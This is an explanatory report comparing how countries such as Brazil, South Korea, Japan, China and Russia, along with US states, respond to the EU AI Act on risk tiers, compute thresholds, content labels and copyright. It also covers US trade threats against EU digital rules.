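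The Brazilian Senate's text follows the EU's AI Act in sorting systems by risk and borrows the term "systemic risk" for certain general-purpose models. But it would also make developers pay for copyrighted works used to train commercial models. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* calls this stricter than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States. The text's maximum fine of 50 million reais matches the one in Brazil's data protection law.

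Brazilian regulators are already making AI rules while the bill is pending. TozziniFreire describes a rule from Brazil's medical council, in force since August, that prohibits AI systems from communicating diagnoses directly to patients.

| Country | Status in early December 2026 | Similar to the four jurisdictions | Different from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | High-impact category (EU); 10²⁶ threshold (US) | Very low fines; no EU-style bans |
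| Japan | Fully in force since September 2025 | Emphasis on promoting AI (US federal policy, Russia) | No fines |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk tiers (EU); labels (EU and China) | National AI fund within the law |
| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Restricted practices (EU); labels (EU and China) | State AI platform within the law |
| Brazil | Bill in the Chamber of Deputies | Risk tiers and systemic risk (EU) | Compulsory payment for training on copyrighted works |

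### Why countries copy so selectively

The AI Act is difficult to copy. CEPA cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who argues that it combines product safety audits, fundamental rights tests and voluntary codes in a way that even EU lawyers struggle to follow. A small ministry could translate the text quickly but still lack staff who can apply it.

Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, makes a similar point about expertise and adds that some governments may avoid the EU's model because they want their own rules. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports concern that European rules may not fit the social norms, economies and enforcement capacity of developing countries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects the cost of adopting a regulatory model to matter more to these countries than the quality of the rights it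 gives people.

Some countries also prefer to wait. Canada's AI bill, which resembled the AI Act, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Switzerland has chosen narrower changes to existing laws. Norway is bringing the AI Act into its own law, but it is a weak example of voluntary imitation because its single-market agreement with the EU gives it a strong reason to adopt the Act.

### How to tell copying from coincidence

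Two laws can share wording because both draw on the same source. The AI Act and California's SB 53 both describe AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The wording comes largely from a definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. If a third country adopted it, readers could not tell from the wording alone whether that country had followed the EU, California or the OECD.

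Software can compare many documents at once, but it can't show on its own whether one borrowed from another. Prenga (2024), in *AI regulation in the EU, the US and China*, compared official documents by counting words and measuring which words appear together. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (2026) used language models to measure how similar in meaning ethical theories are to the AI Act, and warns that such an association "makes no claim about the direction in which ideas traveled". Both methods measure only resemblance, so researchers would also need to know what the drafters had read to establish borrowing.

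*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) finds governments adopting increasingly similar rhetoric and plans. But strategies are easy to imitate because they usually put no duties on anyone. Musthafa and Arundhati go further, arguing from statutes that the AI Act influences laws elsewhere. They may be right, but their method also makes it hard to distinguish the Act's influence from that of a shared source.

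An odd or arbitrary detail shared by two laws is better evidence of copying than a sensible one. Any legislature might decide that chatbots should identify themselves, but few would think to mention wildfire forecasting. New York's amending bill almost certainly copied California's law, since both mention it and New York's bill came later.

Russia's law covers models with at least one billion parameters, and a recital of the EU's AI Act uses the same number as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Russia's national AI strategy already contained the figure in February 2024, months before the EU formally adopted the Act and only weeks after the negotiated text became public. Russian officials could have seen that text, but a simpler explanation is that both sides chose a round number that engineers also use.

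Drafting records are the best evidence of whether a country copied foreign laws. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) traces the Brazilian bill to a year of work by a committee of jurists, whose long report surveyed foreign rules, including the EU's draft. The *Parliamentary Study on the Legislative Regulation of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine, 2026) examines laws in the EU, Vietnam, South Korea, Peru and Japan, among others. If Ukraine passes an AI law, historians will be able to check which of these laws its legislators followed.

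The Thomson Reuters Foundation has measured how often companies cite the AI Act, a narrower question than whether countries copy it. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that the foundation examined disclosures from 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the Act had headquarters outside the EU. American companies made up 35% of the non-EU companies, or about one in six of all companies citing the Act.

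These percentages don't measure how many companies cite the Act, and the foundation itself calls the effect "not yet broad-based". A company can also mention a law in a policy without changing a product. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) makes the same objection, distinguishing influence from impact.

### Did Brussels and California copy each other?

The EU probably took the idea of a compute threshold from the United States. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold in December 2023, two months after President Biden's order set one, and some of them had reportedly wanted the same figure, 10²⁶.

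The evidence that California borrowed from the EU is weaker. California's SB 53 passed two months after the EU published its Code of Practice, and both require a safety framework and incident reports, with a longest reporting deadline of 15 days. But an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required written safety protocols, and it dates from 2024, before experts began drafting the Code. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill and commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, which helped shape SB 53.

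Drafters on both sides could also look at what developers were doing. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and several had already published theirs. The similarities between SB 53 and the Code therefore probably come more from the companies than from either government.

Crum (2025) argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that the AI Act's influence abroad fits "experimentalist governance" better than the Brussels effect. Under experimentalist governance, authorities agree on broad aims, try different methods and revise them after comparing results. The compute threshold spread from the US federal government to the EU and then, with different numbers, to California and South Korea, which looks more like officials learning from one another than copying one jurisdiction's rules.

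### American trade threats and the EU's answer

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign taxes, fines and regulations that he considered unfair to American technology companies. That April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. In August Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

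The threats became more specific later that year. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules, which the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called blackmail. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the EU's law on online content. The US trade representative then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named France's Mistral AI as a possible target. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen much of the EU's digital legislation, from entering the country.

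The EU did not retaliate. Officials insisted that its right to regulate was not negotiable, and the Commission published the Code and kept fining American companies under other laws.

It is harder to tell whether the pressure weakened the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus five days before Lutnick spoke, and the late standards were reason enough to propose it. But American pressure had been building since February, so it may have made the decision easier. The final amendments did not change the duties on frontier models. Any effect of the threats on those duties is more likely to appear in how the Commission uses its power to fine.

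Most of the threats concerned digital taxes and the EU's rules for online platforms. The letter about the Code is the clearest case of the US government opposing European rules for frontier models, but it did not stop them.

### Do Chinese developers follow the AI Act?

Chinese developers can meet their legal duties without signing the EU's Code. The Commission has not published any answers from the Chinese firms it questioned, so outsiders can't yet tell whether they comply.

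DeepSeek's record in Italy suggests that Chinese companies respond to specific enforcement. In January 2025, the company told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority blocked its chatbot. About a year later, DeepSeek settled a separate case with Italy's competition authority by promising clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent facts. Adding a warning in Italian costs little and does not require DeepSeek to change the model that people use in China.

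Chinese developers are also not unusual in saying nothing about the AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among the providers in its study, only Mistral explicitly mentioned the Act in its privacy documents. Providers used terms from the EU's older data protection law much more often. This is weak evidence about the Act's safety duties, because a privacy policy would not normally cover a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

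The AI Act's requirement to publish a summary of a model's training content is easier to check from outside, because researchers could look for the summary whenever DeepSeek or Alibaba offers a new model in the EU.

### Labels are the point of agreement

The EU and China agree most closely on labelling AI-generated content. The University of Turku finds the same move towards labelling in American state proposals, though the scope of the rules still varies. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have labelling rules too.

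Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. 이 and 남 report that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the hidden marks.

Suppose a company sells the same video generator in Shanghai and Paris. In China, it must place a visible label where the mandatory standard requires and identify the service that made the video in the metadata. In the EU, it must add a detectable mark, but the Act does not prescribe one technical format. The company could put both the Chinese metadata and the EU mark in every file. It might still show the Chinese visible label only to users in China, because the EU generally requires whoever publishes a deepfake, not the company that made the generator, to disclose it visibly.

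Neither the EU nor China clearly copied the other, and both were responding to the same videos. The European Commission proposed requiring people to disclose deepfakes in April 2021, and the Cyberspace Administration of China published its first draft on synthetic content in January 2022. China's rules became binding more than three years before the EU's.

There is a stronger hint of coordination in California. In October 2025 the state postponed its labelling law, the AI Transparency Act, from January to 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's duties began. The matching date makes compliance easier for companies, though California also requires large providers to offer a free tool for detecting content generated by their AI systems.

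### What Russia took and what it rejected

Russia's law has a little in common with China's rules and the EU's. Its check for traditional values resembles China's requirement to uphold socialist values, but the check is voluntary.

The duties that Russia's government dropped from the March 2026 draft were much closer to the AI Act. The surviving copyright exemption, like the EU's, requires lawful access to a work, but it covers only approved domestic models.

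There is no sign that Russian legislators borrowed California's safety frameworks or reporting duties. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) compares AI laws in Russia, the EU, Britain, China, Brazil and the United States and concludes that approaches differ significantly. Russia differs on frontier models in having almost no rules for them.

### Which response is most common

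| Response | Consumer-facing rules | Rules on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or adopting similar rules | Content labels in the EU, China, South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan | New York and Illinois followed California; South Korea uses the American threshold |
| Complying abroad only | DeepSeek promised clearer warnings in Italy | No well-documented case |
| Ignoring | Japan set no binding labelling duty | Japan, Kazakhstan and Russia have no compute-based safety duties |
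| Retaliating | US tariff threats over EU platform rules | US opposition to the EU's Code, without a separate sanction |

Governments most often respond to consumer-facing rules by adopting similar ones. Labelling requirements are popular and cheap, and inspectors need little expertise to check for a label. Governments can also arrive at the same rule independently because the problem is so visible, so the number of similar laws overstates how much they copy each other.

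Companies more often limit these protections to the place that requires them. Privacy rules offer a precedent. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared visits to 525 popular websites from different countries and found that visits from Germany and Spain made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than visits from outside the EU. Only 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in every country. The paper calls this a "Brussels shield" because EU law protects people in Europe but does little for anyone else.

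Governments most often ignore the rules for frontier models. South Korea appears to be the only one of the five countries with a compute-based safety duty in force, and Brazil's version is stuck in the Chamber of Deputies. The clearest copying is within the United States, where New York and Illinois could reuse definitions that developers already had to follow.

Governments may ignore these rules without rejecting them, since most have no frontier developer at home and few people who could evaluate a model. People in Kazakhstan, for example, may still benefit from a test that a developer runs for California or the EU, at no cost to their government. But Kazakhstan's officials would not receive the developer's incident reports or have any say in what the developer tested for.
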